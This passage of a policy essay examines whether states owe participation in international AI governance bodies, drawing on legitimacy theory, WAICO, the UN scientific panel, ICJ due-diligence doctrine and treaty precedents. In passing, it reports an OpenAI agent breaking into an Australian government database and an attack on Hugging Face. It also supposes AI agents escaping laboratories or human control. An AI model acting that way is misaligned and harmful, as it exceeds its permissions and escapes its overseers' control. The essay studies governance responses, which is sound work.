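States can't owe their participation to every organisation that offers to govern AI. The natural duty of justice, as Waldron defends it, covers only institutions that are just and able to do their work. Kenya, for example, owed no obedience to the unfair licensing authority in the earlier example. So anyone who says states must join a body has to explain what makes it worth joining.

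A state can owe participation to a body that is imperfect and has some rules the state dislikes. Governments disagree about what an ideal AI body would look like, and if each held out for its own ideal, they would never build one. Suppose an international body requires six weeks of outside testing before a company releases a model, and British officials think four would be enough. If Britain complied only with rules it already agreed with, its membership would reassure nobody. A body worth joining gives Britain a reason to require six weeks simply because the body set that rule, which philosophers call a content-independent reason.

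### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) is the best-known attempt to say when a global institution deserves this kind of support. Buchanan and Keohane had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, and they didn't discuss AI. By legitimacy they mean a right to rule, which a body can lack even if most people believe it has one. They don't require a legitimate institution to be fully just, because progress towards justice needs working institutions, and withdrawing support from every institution that falls short would be self-defeating. On their view, critics of a legitimate but flawed body should try to reform it rather than reject it.

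They propose three criteria:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The body must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide something that states can't get without it. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better without excessive costs of switching.
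- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct must roughly match its own procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane's example of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and UN oversight bodies allegedly ignored their own procedures.

A body can fall short on one of these conditions and still deserve support. Its claim to states' participation grows stronger as it meets more of them, and meets them more fully. If an AI inspectorate were badly run but no other body could carry out inspections, states would have good reason to keep it going while they fixed it.

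Outsiders often can't tell whether a body meets the criteria, because insiders know much more about it. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also require a legitimate body to provide reliable information, justify its main decisions publicly and let critics challenge the terms of its accountability. Accountability alone is not enough. They point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors rather than to the people its rules affect. They compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, in which case the buyer should assume the worst.

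Some of what an AI body learned would be too dangerous to publish, such as how a model helped testers design a pathogen. Buchanan and Keohane's presumption of openness allows for this, because it is very strong but not absolute. The body could still publish its votes, procedures and reasons, and let trusted experts from several countries see the rest. Those experts should include some whom the frontier states didn't choose.

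### Are good results enough?

Erman and Furendal (2024), political theorists at Stockholm University, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* that discussions of AI governance concentrate on good and bad outcomes and neglect procedure. They hold that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and that much existing global AI governance lacks important properties needed for legitimacy. They would therefore object to a body run by a small group of engineers, even if it met all three criteria and published everything it did.

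Erman and Furendal explain in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that if we look only at results, governance is reduced to carrying out an agenda that somebody has already set. Suppose the engineers cut the risk of catastrophe by 90% but spend nothing on AI-generated propaganda, which worries Kenyans more. Even if the engineers chose well, Kenyans had no part in the choice. Erman and Furendal describe a democratic ideal in which the people affected by a decision should have a direct or indirect say in it on equal terms.

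Erman and Furendal (2025), in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reason that AI's development and deployment should arguably be under democratic control because AI affects everyone. That claim is very broad, since American interest rates also affect everyone and few people think Malawians should vote on them. It is more convincing for decisions that expose people to grave danger, because Malawians can't protect themselves from such decisions through their own government.

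Buchanan and Keohane reject global democracy as a condition of legitimacy. They argue that no worldwide public habitually debates common questions, and that many of the governments that would have to represent their people in a global federation are themselves undemocratic. But a democratic minimum can be much more modest than a world parliament. Erman and Furendal (2026), in their chapter *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, refer to a "chain of legitimacy". In the European Union, for example, authority passes from voters to the national governments they elect, and then to the commissioners those governments appoint. Erman and Furendal also argue that legitimate AI governance needs robust law and not just voluntary guidelines, which counts against relying for long on texts like the Paris Call.

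How much democracy a body needs should depend on what it does. Nobody should vote on whether a model can help make a pathogen, and a scientific panel would be less useful if governments could outvote its findings. But expertise can't settle how much risk to accept or whose work must stop. Erman and Furendal's objection is therefore strong against a body that licenses or halts development, and fairly weak against one that reports evidence. In an emergency, states might reasonably use an undemocratic body to prevent a disaster, but they would then owe the people they left out a say in what came next.

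### How to count votes

Most UN bodies give each state one vote. This protects small countries, but states with less than a tenth of the world's population could in theory form a two-thirds majority. If votes were proportional to population, China and India would together have more than a third of them. China would have about four times as many as the United States, and Malawi would have about one in 400.

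Votes could also be weighted by capability, measured for example by a country's share of the world's AI chips, much as votes in the International Monetary Fund are roughly weighted by economic size. Frontier states would be easier to bring in because they could block any rule they thought ruinous. But this would give the most power to the governments whose companies create the danger, and the United States might have a majority on its own.

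Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, raises this problem for Christiano. If votes should reflect what each party has at stake, then rules that states make by equal votes are illegitimate whenever their stakes are unequal. This holds even if states with more at stake put more effort into the negotiations, because what matters is who has the authority to make the rules. Lefkowitz thinks the real advantage of a system based on agreements is that states may decide whether to enter them. A duty to join takes away some of that freedom, so a body that relies on such a duty needs fairer voting rules than one that states may join or ignore.

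A frontier AI catastrophe could kill a Malawian as easily as an American, which favours giving states an equal say over how much risk is acceptable. But a halt to development would mainly burden the frontier states, which favours extra protection for them. A simple majority of members could therefore order an investigation or publish a warning, while a long halt would need separate majorities among the frontier states and among everyone else. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a similar rule. If its parties can't reach consensus on faster cuts, they may decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The AI version would give the United States and China each a veto over long halts, but neither is likely to join without one.

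### Governments that don't answer to voters

China's government might have one of those vetoes, although its citizens can't vote it out. According to Buchanan and Keohane, the consent of a government that systematically violates its citizens' rights can't make an institution legitimate, because such a government has no legitimacy to pass on. They also reject requiring every state's consent, since that would give tyrannies a veto. They presume that an institution is illegitimate unless it has the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect rights.

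That presumption doesn't require every democracy to agree. A body set up to prevent unjust wars would hardly lose legitimacy because a democracy waging one objected. By the same reasoning, an American refusal to join would not make an AI body illegitimate if many other democracies supported it.

A club of democracies couldn't inspect a laboratory in Beijing. China should have a seat because its companies create part of the risk and because over a billion Chinese citizens face it. Giving its government a seat doesn't mean that the government represents them. Democracies also fail to represent some of the people affected, since they answer to their own voters and tend to neglect foreigners. Chinese citizens and Malawian farmers would therefore both need the kind of independent groups that Buchanan and Keohane want, with the information to challenge an institution on behalf of people whom no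 member government speaks for.

### Seats for companies

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have addressed the Security Council, and nine companies signed the Paris Call. According to Erman and Furendal, such companies' research gives them epistemic authority, meaning that others trust their judgement about what counts as knowledge, and their products and investments give them market authority. But nobody has authorised them to decide on anyone else's behalf, which would make them what Erman and Furendal call democratic agents. Voters can grant that authorisation directly, or an elected body can delegate it. States delegated a task of this kind to the Red Cross, which monitors humanitarian law under the Geneva Conventions, but Erman and Furendal see little prospect of states doing the same for AI companies.

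Erman and Furendal argue that a company can still be an "agent of democracy" if it strengthens values such as transparency and accountability. OpenAI did so when it let outside investigators read the transcripts of the attack on Hugging Face. Erman and Furendal also warn that companies' commitments to such values may be "ethics washing", and that inviting companies to help make rules can let them capture the regulator.

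This suggests that companies should have to give evidence to an international body but should not vote in it. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang is more generous to companies and proposes an advisory council in which affected communities, technology developers and member states each have an equal voice. Advising would give developers less power than voting, and communities that diplomats rarely hear would gain. But the developers would know far more than the other members and could afford the best lawyers. The communities would need money for their own experts before the three groups had an equal voice in practice.

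### A body that is too strong

An international body with the power to halt dangerous AI would also have some power to decide which countries may have advanced AI. Its officials could refuse licences to countries that were catching up, leak one company's secrets to another or overlook the military projects of favoured states. If the body ran its own frontier models, a government or faction that took control of it could become very hard to resist. In a 2026 chapter, Erman and Furendal warn that concentrated control by powerful states and corporations risks entrenching global hierarchies, and an international body could become the means of doing so.

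Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge that a ban on violating basic rights does not address the complaint that rich countries dominate global institutions. But they argue that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states inside an institution than outside one. This argument is persuasive for a body that shares evidence or sends inspectors. Malawi, for example, is already exposed to whatever American companies do, so it is better off with an inspector it doesn't control than with none.

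The argument is less persuasive for licensing. The United States could try on its own to stop Malawi from training a large model, but other countries would have no duty to help. If a supposedly legitimate body refused Malawi a licence, it would claim that all countries had a duty to cooperate, and Malawi would find it harder to get help elsewhere. The frontier states could use such refusals to make their temporary lead permanent.

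Some limits would make this less likely. The body should not build frontier models. Inspectors who report a violation should not also decide the penalty, and states should be able to appeal to independent judges. An emergency halt could lapse after 30 days unless a larger majority renewed it. Buchanan and Keohane also suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaties behind such institutions, so the body's defenders would have to argue for it again.

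These limits could also weaken the body when it is most needed. Appeals take time, and a state that wanted to race could use a renewal vote to escape. It makes sense to begin with a body too weak to dominate anyone and add powers as the safeguards prove effective. Huang similarly recommends a framework treaty that states extend with protocols as they agree on more.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

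China has already founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more states, including Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The list of 37 signatories in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, but no member of the European Union or the G7.

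On 6 November, China's NPC Standing Committee approved ratification of the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) (*全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The organisation was still being set up.

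For now, WAICO looks more like a development agency than a safety regulator. According to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026), who went through the agreement article by article, it deals only with civilian AI. It is to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, train people, encourage open-source software, and coordinate members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Addressing AI's risks is among its purposes, but none of the functions Magliveras lists is to inspect, license or halt anything. Guo said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and on building the abilities of the Global South.

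A Council of all the members makes the decisions. Two-thirds of them must be present, and they must try for consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough. If the original 29 signatories all ratified, 20 could meet and 14 could decide. (Magliveras says 13, which is just short of two-thirds.) The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and with three members a quorum would be two. One of those two could decide alone, as Magliveras fears, only if the other abstained. He is right that an organisation this small would defeat its own purpose.

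WAICO would give each member one vote, including China, which would have about two-fifths of the total among the July signatories if votes were allocated by population. As host and founder, China will still have great influence, because most of the other members have little AI technology of their own. SESEC asks whether they will end up adopting Chinese-led standards. Money could also bring influence. Members pay according to a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, but WAICO may also accept contributions from corporations, individuals and other governments if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's purposes.

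Any state may apply to join, subject to the Council's approval. A member may leave by giving at least a year's written notice, though it still owes any unpaid contributions. These terms are reasonable for an organisation that trains engineers, but a body that restrained an AI race would need stricter ones, because a frontier state could give notice and spend the year preparing to race once it ended.

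### WAICO, the UN and the September Call

The obvious alternatives to WAICO are the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, and the institution that the September Call asks states to explore. The table compares them on the standards above.

| Standard | WAICO | UN panel and Dialogue | Institution in the September Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic human rights | No record yet | No obvious violations | Depends on its charter |
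| Benefit for safety | Small, unless it gains new powers | Shared evidence and regular talks | Large, if it can verify limits |
| Integrity | No record yet | Short but encouraging record | No record |
| Information | Council has yet to settle many procedures | Panel publishes its findings | Depends on its charter |
| Support from democracies | Several, none from the G7 | Broad, but the United States objected | Many endorse exploring it |
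| Say for those affected | One vote per member, open to all states | All UN members can take part | Undecided |

WAICO's members include Belarus and Myanmar, whose governments jail their opponents. If WAICO kept providing tools that helped these governments find dissidents, it would fail the most basic of Buchanan and Keohane's criteria, which concerns human rights. Having them as members doesn't alone make it illegitimate, since both countries also belong to the UN.

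The UN panel has the best record, though a short one. The General Assembly approved its forty members by an overwhelming vote in February 2026, over strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel has since shown some independence by publishing its account of the attack on Hugging Face, but it can't make anyone change what they do. Magliveras thinks the UN's present initiatives can't lead to binding rules, and he expects newcomers such as WAICO to take over work that the UN should have done.

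The institution proposed in the September Call would add the most to safety, because neither WAICO nor the UN panel can verify what a laboratory does. But it does not exist yet, so no state can owe it obedience.

These bodies can be compatible. Kenya and South Africa signed the WAICO agreement, and their presidents also signed the September Call. One of WAICO's functions is to bring global governance closer to the UN process, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke at its launch. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he said there that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

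### One body or a network

Some experts would welcome this variety. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings commentary, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) call it premature to consolidate AI governance in one organisation. They argue that AI changes too quickly and raises too many kinds of problem for any single body to have the necessary knowledge. They prefer a network of governments, standards organisations, companies and experts, modelled on the internet, which no central authority governs. If one part of a network fails, others can carry on. Overlapping efforts also serve as experiments that show which approaches work better, and allies can cooperate closely without waiting for the whole world to agree.

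For research, testing methods and technical standards, they are probably right, since a mistake by one institute does limited damage. States would meet their duty by contributing to some of this work, and it wouldn't matter much which part they chose.

Limits on dangerous development are different. The internet is resilient because messages can travel around a broken link, but a developer could likewise avoid a strict regulator by moving to a lenient one. Kerry and colleagues partly concede this, admitting that the internet's engineers had to add security and privacy afterwards and that no broad agreement on military AI is possible unless the United States and China agree first. They wrote in February 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face. Verification requires the frontier states to have common limits and inspectors they all trust, even if several organisations share the work.

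A network can also put poor countries at a disadvantage. Kerry and colleagues cite an estimate that total AI investment is $763 billion in the United States and $97 billion in China, and their map of the internet's main connections shows very little in Africa. A network that grows around the existing centres will give those centres the most influence. Malawi can send a delegate to one assembly far more easily than to twenty working groups, and it may not know which group to complain to if something goes wrong. The commentary recommends wider access to standards bodies for low- and middle-income countries, which would help if someone paid for their delegates.

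If Malawi's small foreign ministry has to choose where to spend its time, it should cooperate with the UN panel, which supplies evidence that everyone needs and requires very little in return. It should also support talks on a body that can verify limits, and press for a vote in that body. It may join WAICO for the training and technology, but the risk of catastrophe doesn't oblige it to join while WAICO can't check frontier developers, including Chinese ones. If China let inspectors from other members into its laboratories, WAICO would offer something that no UN body now provides, and the case that Malawi has a duty to join would be much stronger. Western governments that didn't want to join would then have good reason to request observer status, which the Council can grant to any state.

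## Does international law already require states to take part?

No rule of international law requires states to join an international body for frontier AI. Governments usually set up such bodies by treaty, and under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that is not a party to it unless that state consents. Article 35 adds that the state must accept the obligation expressly and in writing. If 150 governments agreed by treaty to license frontier models and the United States and China did not join, neither country would have a legal duty to obey the licensing office.

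Many treaties require a state to ratify as well as sign before it becomes a party. But under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed such a treaty must not defeat its purpose before ratifying, unless it makes clear that it won't become a party. Kenya and South Africa took on this modest duty when they signed the WAICO agreement. Their presidents also signed the September Call, but that created no such duty because the Call isn't a treaty.

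One binding international treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024, and the United States signed it that September. The law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the convention does not specifically address the risk of human extinction. Its parties must consider whether to ban certain uses of AI, but each decides for itself.

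A treaty rule can bind states that haven't joined the treaty if it is also customary international law, as Article 38 of the Vienna Convention recognises. A rule becomes custom when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. The Vienna Convention is an example, since the United States has never ratified it but treats most of its rules as custom. A state developing frontier AI that rejects every AI treaty therefore still has whatever duties custom and the UN Charter impose.

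### Duties that need no new treaty

Nearly every state has accepted the United Nations Charter. Article 1(3) lists cooperation on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems among the UN's purposes. Article 55 adds health, and in Article 56 members "pledge themselves to take joint and separate action" with the UN to achieve these aims. A pandemic caused by a pathogen that someone designed with AI would be an international health problem. But the pledge doesn't specify what action members must take. A government could plausibly keep the pledge by sending experts to the UN's scientific panel on AI while opposing every proposal for an inspectorate.

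States have no general duty to negotiate either. In 2018 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, rejected Bolivia's claim that Chile had to negotiate over access to the Pacific, because Chile had never bound itself to do so. The duty exists where states have accepted it, as the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did for nuclear disarmament, and in some disputes over things that states share. In 1969 the Court told West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands to negotiate over the North Sea seabed. It said the talks had to be meaningful, so no state could insist on its own position without considering any change to it.

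No treaty yet requires states to negotiate in good faith over frontier AI. The dialogue on AI between the United States and China seems to rest on a political understanding, so even those two governments have probably not legally bound themselves to negotiate limits.

The duty to prevent serious harm in other countries has more force. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), on climate change, traces the duty back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and trees across the border in the US state of Washington. A private company owned the smelter, but in 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible. It declared that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country, where there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

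In 1949 the International Court of Justice stated a broader rule that was not limited to pollution. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and dozens of sailors had died. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. It held that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

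The Pulp Mills case of 2010 made the duty more precise. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river between them. The Court held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities on its territory that significantly damage another state's environment, and must assess the likely effects of such projects in advance. It found that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly, but did not find that Uruguay had failed to prevent pollution.

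Under the duty of due diligence, a state must take the care that its circumstances reasonably require, and it does not break the law merely because harm occurs. If an AI agent escaped from a well-regulated American laboratory despite every sensible precaution, the United States would not have violated this duty, but it could have if it had never required the laboratory to take precautions.

### The climate opinion of 2025

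In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do about climate change. The Court's fifteen judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. Their opinion is not legally binding, but it carries substantial legal, political and moral weight, according to *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

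The Court held that the duty to prevent harm applies even where many states contribute to the harm and nobody can easily work out each one's share. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct damage from one country to another, as at Trail, and others' argument that the climate treaties displaced the older rules. Another law firm's summary, Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, adds that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole. A state may therefore complain even if it has not been harmed itself.

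The Court also said that due diligence requires a state to regulate private companies as well as public bodies, monitor them and enforce the rules. The state must actively seek the scientific information it needs, take account of international standards, including some that are not binding, and sometimes notify and consult other countries. The more likely and serious the harm, the more care states must take, and rich countries with capable governments must do more than poor ones.

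On cooperation, the Court wrote that states "are not required to conclude treaties" but must make good-faith efforts to find suitable forms of collective action. They have some choice about how to cooperate, but they may not use it as an excuse for failing to cooperate, or treat their efforts as voluntary and exempt from outside review. The Court added that the customary duties help determine whether existing arrangements are still adequate or whether states must do more together, possibly by making new treaties. This comes close to a legal duty to help create an institution when nothing less will work.

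The passage on non-parties matters most to a state that wants to stay out. Every state has the same customary duties, whether or not it has joined the climate treaties. If a non-party cooperates with the parties in a way equivalent to membership, that may in certain instances be enough to fulfil its duties. If it doesn't, it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies satisfy customary law. A party can show this more easily, because full compliance with the treaties in good faith suggests, but doesn't guarantee, that it has substantially met its customary duties.

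A state that joins the climate treaties and complies with them can point to this as evidence that it is meeting its general legal duties on climate change. A state that stays out may also be meeting those duties, but it has to prove this itself. The law therefore leaves states free not to join, but makes it harder for them to stay out without acting on climate change.

This burden has limited practical effect unless someone can judge whether a state has met it. The Court can decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. The Trail Smelter dispute also reached a tribunal only because both governments agreed to arbitrate. For now, a frontier state would have to defend its record mainly to other governments and its own citizens.

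### Does the climate reasoning reach AI?

The customary duties the Court described are duties to protect the environment. They might cover an AI-designed pathogen, since the Court has described the environment as including "the very health of human beings". It is harder to argue that they cover an attack on a bank's or hospital's computers.

The Corfu Channel rule is a better basis for such cases because it concerns the rights of other states in general. For example, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database. Even if the damage was too slight to count as serious harm, Australia could say that the United States now knows that agents developed on its territory sometimes break into foreign systems. The US government would struggle to plead ignorance the next time. The rule doesn't require proof that officials wanted the attack, but it does depend on what they knew and could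 have done.

Governments disagree about how far this rule applies online. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including an American and a Chinese member, agreed that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving computers. The group presented this as a voluntary norm, and several governments have since doubted that it is binding law. A court that shared those governments' doubts could still find that a state must control a model that helps people make pathogens, but not one that helps them steal data.

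The scientific evidence is also weaker for AI than for climate change. The Court demanded a high standard of care on climate partly because it considered the risk "indisputably established". Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the same standard doesn't automatically apply. But the Court agreed with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state breaches its duty of care if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The attack on Hugging Face and the UK institute's hacking tests are surely plausible indications of some serious risks, if not of extinction. If the UN's scientific panel reported stronger evidence, governments would find it harder to justify doing little. The panel could therefore make states' existing legal duties more demanding, even though it has no power to give orders.

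In another respect, the law fits AI better than it fits climate change. So few countries host frontier developers that it should be easier to identify the state responsible for a harm, as it was in the Trail Smelter case, where the fumes came from a single smelter in Canada.

The Court's reasoning about non-parties, however, has little application to AI so far. It relied on climate treaties that nearly every state has joined, and on a general practice of following them. There is no comparable AI treaty, and WAICO has no rules on how to keep a frontier model under control. No such safety body exists, so American policy cannot be compared with membership of one.

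If most states joined a body that set and verified limits, its standards could become evidence of what ordinary care requires. The United States would then choose between joining, doing something equivalent, and explaining why its own approach was good enough. That possibility gives supporters of the September Call a reason to draft a treaty even if neither the United States nor China, the two frontier states, will sign at first. Supporters could also have the General Assembly, where neither country has a veto, ask the Court for an opinion on AI, though the Court might well give an answer they didn't like.

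### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin and colleagues think existing law already obliges states to act against the risk of extinction. Their argument has four steps.

1. AI may threaten humanity with extinction, although scientists disagree about whether it does.
2. Under the precautionary principle, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. This principle is part of general international law and isn't confined to the environment.
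3. The right to life requires states to protect people from grave threats, including uncertain ones and those that private companies create.
4. States must therefore regulate AI development to reduce the risk of extinction.

They support the third step with European Court of Human Rights decisions about ordinary dangers. The court has held that governments must protect people from a rubbish tip or a reservoir near their homes, and from natural disasters. The threat doesn't have to come from a person, so a model that had escaped human control could count. They use these cases to derive a duty to assess the risks of AI and to regulate how companies set up, license, secure and supervise its development. The duty falls on governments because human rights law does not directly bind companies.

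Druzin and colleagues also reply to the objection that AI's benefits are certain while the risk of extinction is speculative. The legal scholar John McGinnis, for example, thinks regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that the precautionary principle calls for cost-effective measures, which don't have to pass a full cost-benefit test. They note that even Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the principle, accepts a version of it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good reply when the measure is a safety test before release, but it is less convincing for a long halt, given the lives that might be lost through delay.

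The precautionary principle is less secure than Druzin and colleagues' argument requires, as some of their own footnotes show. A World Trade Organization panel said in 2006 that lawyers were still debating whether it was a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote the following year that in general international law it applied only to the environment. The climate opinion supports their argument only in part, because the Court treated precaution as a guide to how much care states must take under their existing duties, not as a separate duty. Anyone who wants to apply it to AI therefore still has to show that one of those duties covers AI.

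The right to life could be that duty, and it doesn't depend on calling an AI attack environmental damage. But the cases don't fully support the argument. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint against Australia in which the Human Rights Committee, a UN body of experts, considered threats that rising seas would pose in 10 to 15 years. The Committee did not find that Australia had violated the right to life, partly because there was still time to protect the islanders. A government could also say there is still time to protect people from AI until the danger looks closer, though some AI researchers think it already does.

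Foreigners may also fall outside the right's protection. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights refers to people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The Court has held that the Covenant can also apply where a state exercises jurisdiction abroad, as an occupying army does. In the climate opinion, the Court declined to say when else a state exercises jurisdiction abroad. A farmer in Malawi whom an American AI model might kill is not under American jurisdiction in any ordinary sense.

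Druzin and colleagues answer with a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad when the activity originates on their territory. The principle is morally right, but neither the United States nor China is a party to the American Convention on Human Rights, which that court interprets. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024, when it refused to hear complaints by young Portuguese applicants about emissions from 32 other countries. Druzin and colleagues add that the right to life is also customary law, which would bind China even though it has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But that doesn't settle whether the customary right protects people abroad.

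The problem matters less for extinction than for harms that fall only on foreigners. Americans have a right to life against their own government, and measures that protected them from extinction would protect Malawians too.

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it establishes only a duty to regulate. Druzin and colleagues leave open what form the regulation should take, and a state's own licensing office could do nearly everything they describe. They also argue that precaution requires cooperation, citing a 2001 dispute over a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Britain and Ireland to exchange information about the plant's risks and work out how to deal with them. This is a useful precedent for sharing incident reports, but the tribunal didn't order either country to join an international body.

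The paper also suggests that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, but acknowledges that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks enough international support. In the Pulp Mills case, the Court held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof. The climate opinion places a narrower burden on non-parties, because it falls on a state that has turned down both the treaties and any equivalent form of cooperation.

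### No fish without the rules

States sometimes discourage others from staying out of an agreement by controlling access to something they want. The United Nations (1995) agreement on fish that swim between national waters and the high seas is an example. During the negotiations, a dispute between Canada and Spain over fishing in the North Atlantic escalated, and Canada seized a Spanish trawler. Overfishing is a collective action problem because a country that rejects catch limits can benefit from everyone else's restraint.

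Under Articles 8 and 17 of the agreement, a state that wants its boats to fish a stock managed by a regional organisation must join the organisation or agree to apply its rules. A state that does neither may not authorise its boats to catch those fish, and it still has a duty to cooperate in conserving them. In return, any state with a real interest in the fishery may join. It would be hard to justify a duty to join an organisation that refused new members.

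As in the climate opinion, a state can satisfy the rule without becoming a member. The other countries only need its boats to respect the limits. An AI agreement could offer the same choice, which would suit a government that objected to joining a UN agency but would accept its inspectors.

The agreement, which entered into force in December 2001, is still subject to the rule that treaties need consent. Its parties accepted the restriction on fishing when they joined. They may take lawful steps to deter boats from other countries, but a shipowner can register a boat in a state that has accepted neither the agreement nor the regional rules. AI developers might similarly look for a lenient government.

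It is also unclear what an AI body could restrict in place of access to fish. Its members could agree to supply advanced chips, or access to the best models, only to states that joined or followed its rules. That would put much more pressure on Kenya than on the United States, which already has both. The scheme would restrain a frontier state only if that state needed something other members controlled, such as Dutch chipmaking machines. A fishery is different because every fleet depends on the same stock.

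### When the Security Council decides for everyone

The UN Security Council can impose obligations without each state signing anything. Under Article 39 of the Charter, it decides whether a threat to the peace exists, and under Article 41 it can order measures that don't involve armed force. Members agreed in Article 25 to carry out its decisions. Article 2(7) normally keeps the UN out of essentially domestic matters, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures of this kind.

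The Council used these powers in April 2004 to adopt resolution 1540, after investigators had exposed a Pakistani scientist's network for selling nuclear technology. The resolution requires every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure dangerous materials, control exports and report to a committee on what they have done. The resolution bound India, Israel and Pakistan even though they had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

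India objected that in Resolution 1540 the Security Council was making law for the whole world, which is usually done by treaty. The objection has some merit, because only fifteen states sit on the Council and most governments had no vote on the resolution. But while the resolution did not need their consent to its specific rules, it still relied on the much more general consent they gave to the Council's powers when they joined the UN.

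Parts of the resolution may already apply to AI. Its controls extend to technology that could help someone design or produce these weapons, if a relevant treaty or a state's own control list includes it. If a government put the files of a dangerous biological model on its list, there would be a good case that it must also guard them against theft.

A new Security Council resolution could go further. The Council called the Ebola outbreak a threat to international peace and security in 2014, so it could surely say the same of an AI model that could help cause a worse outbreak. It also ordered Iraq to admit weapons inspectors in 1991, and in 1993 it set up a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and ordered all states to cooperate with it. In principle, it could create an AI inspectorate and require every country to let the inspectors in.

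In practice, the United States or China could veto such a resolution. Resolution 1540 passed unanimously partly because it targeted non-state actors and did not restrict the permanent members' own weapons. A similar resolution on AI might require every state to protect powerful models from theft, outlaw their use to build biological weapons, and report AI agents that escape across borders. The frontier states could accept this without slowing their AI development. Smaller countries would gain some protection, but they would have good reason to object if the Council later restricted their models while exempting those of its permanent members.

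## Do international bodies work well enough for membership to matter?

A treaty or a Security Council resolution can bind states without making anyone safer. If an AI treaty left governments and companies doing what they would have done anyway, the danger of catastrophe would give no state a reason to join it. Frontier states might still owe Malawians a say in the treaty's rules, but that say would be worth little.

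Membership can matter even if success is unlikely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and a 10% chance that a proposed body would halve that risk. Creating the body would save 4 million lives in expectation. But this assumes that a failed body does no harm. If one state slows down because it trusts a treaty that its rival is secretly breaking, the less careful developer may take the lead.

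### What 224 studies found

The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 review in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by team members Poirier and Hoffman, summarises it for policymakers. Hoffman writes on Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Because one study might measure child labour and another trade, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by the uncertainty about it.

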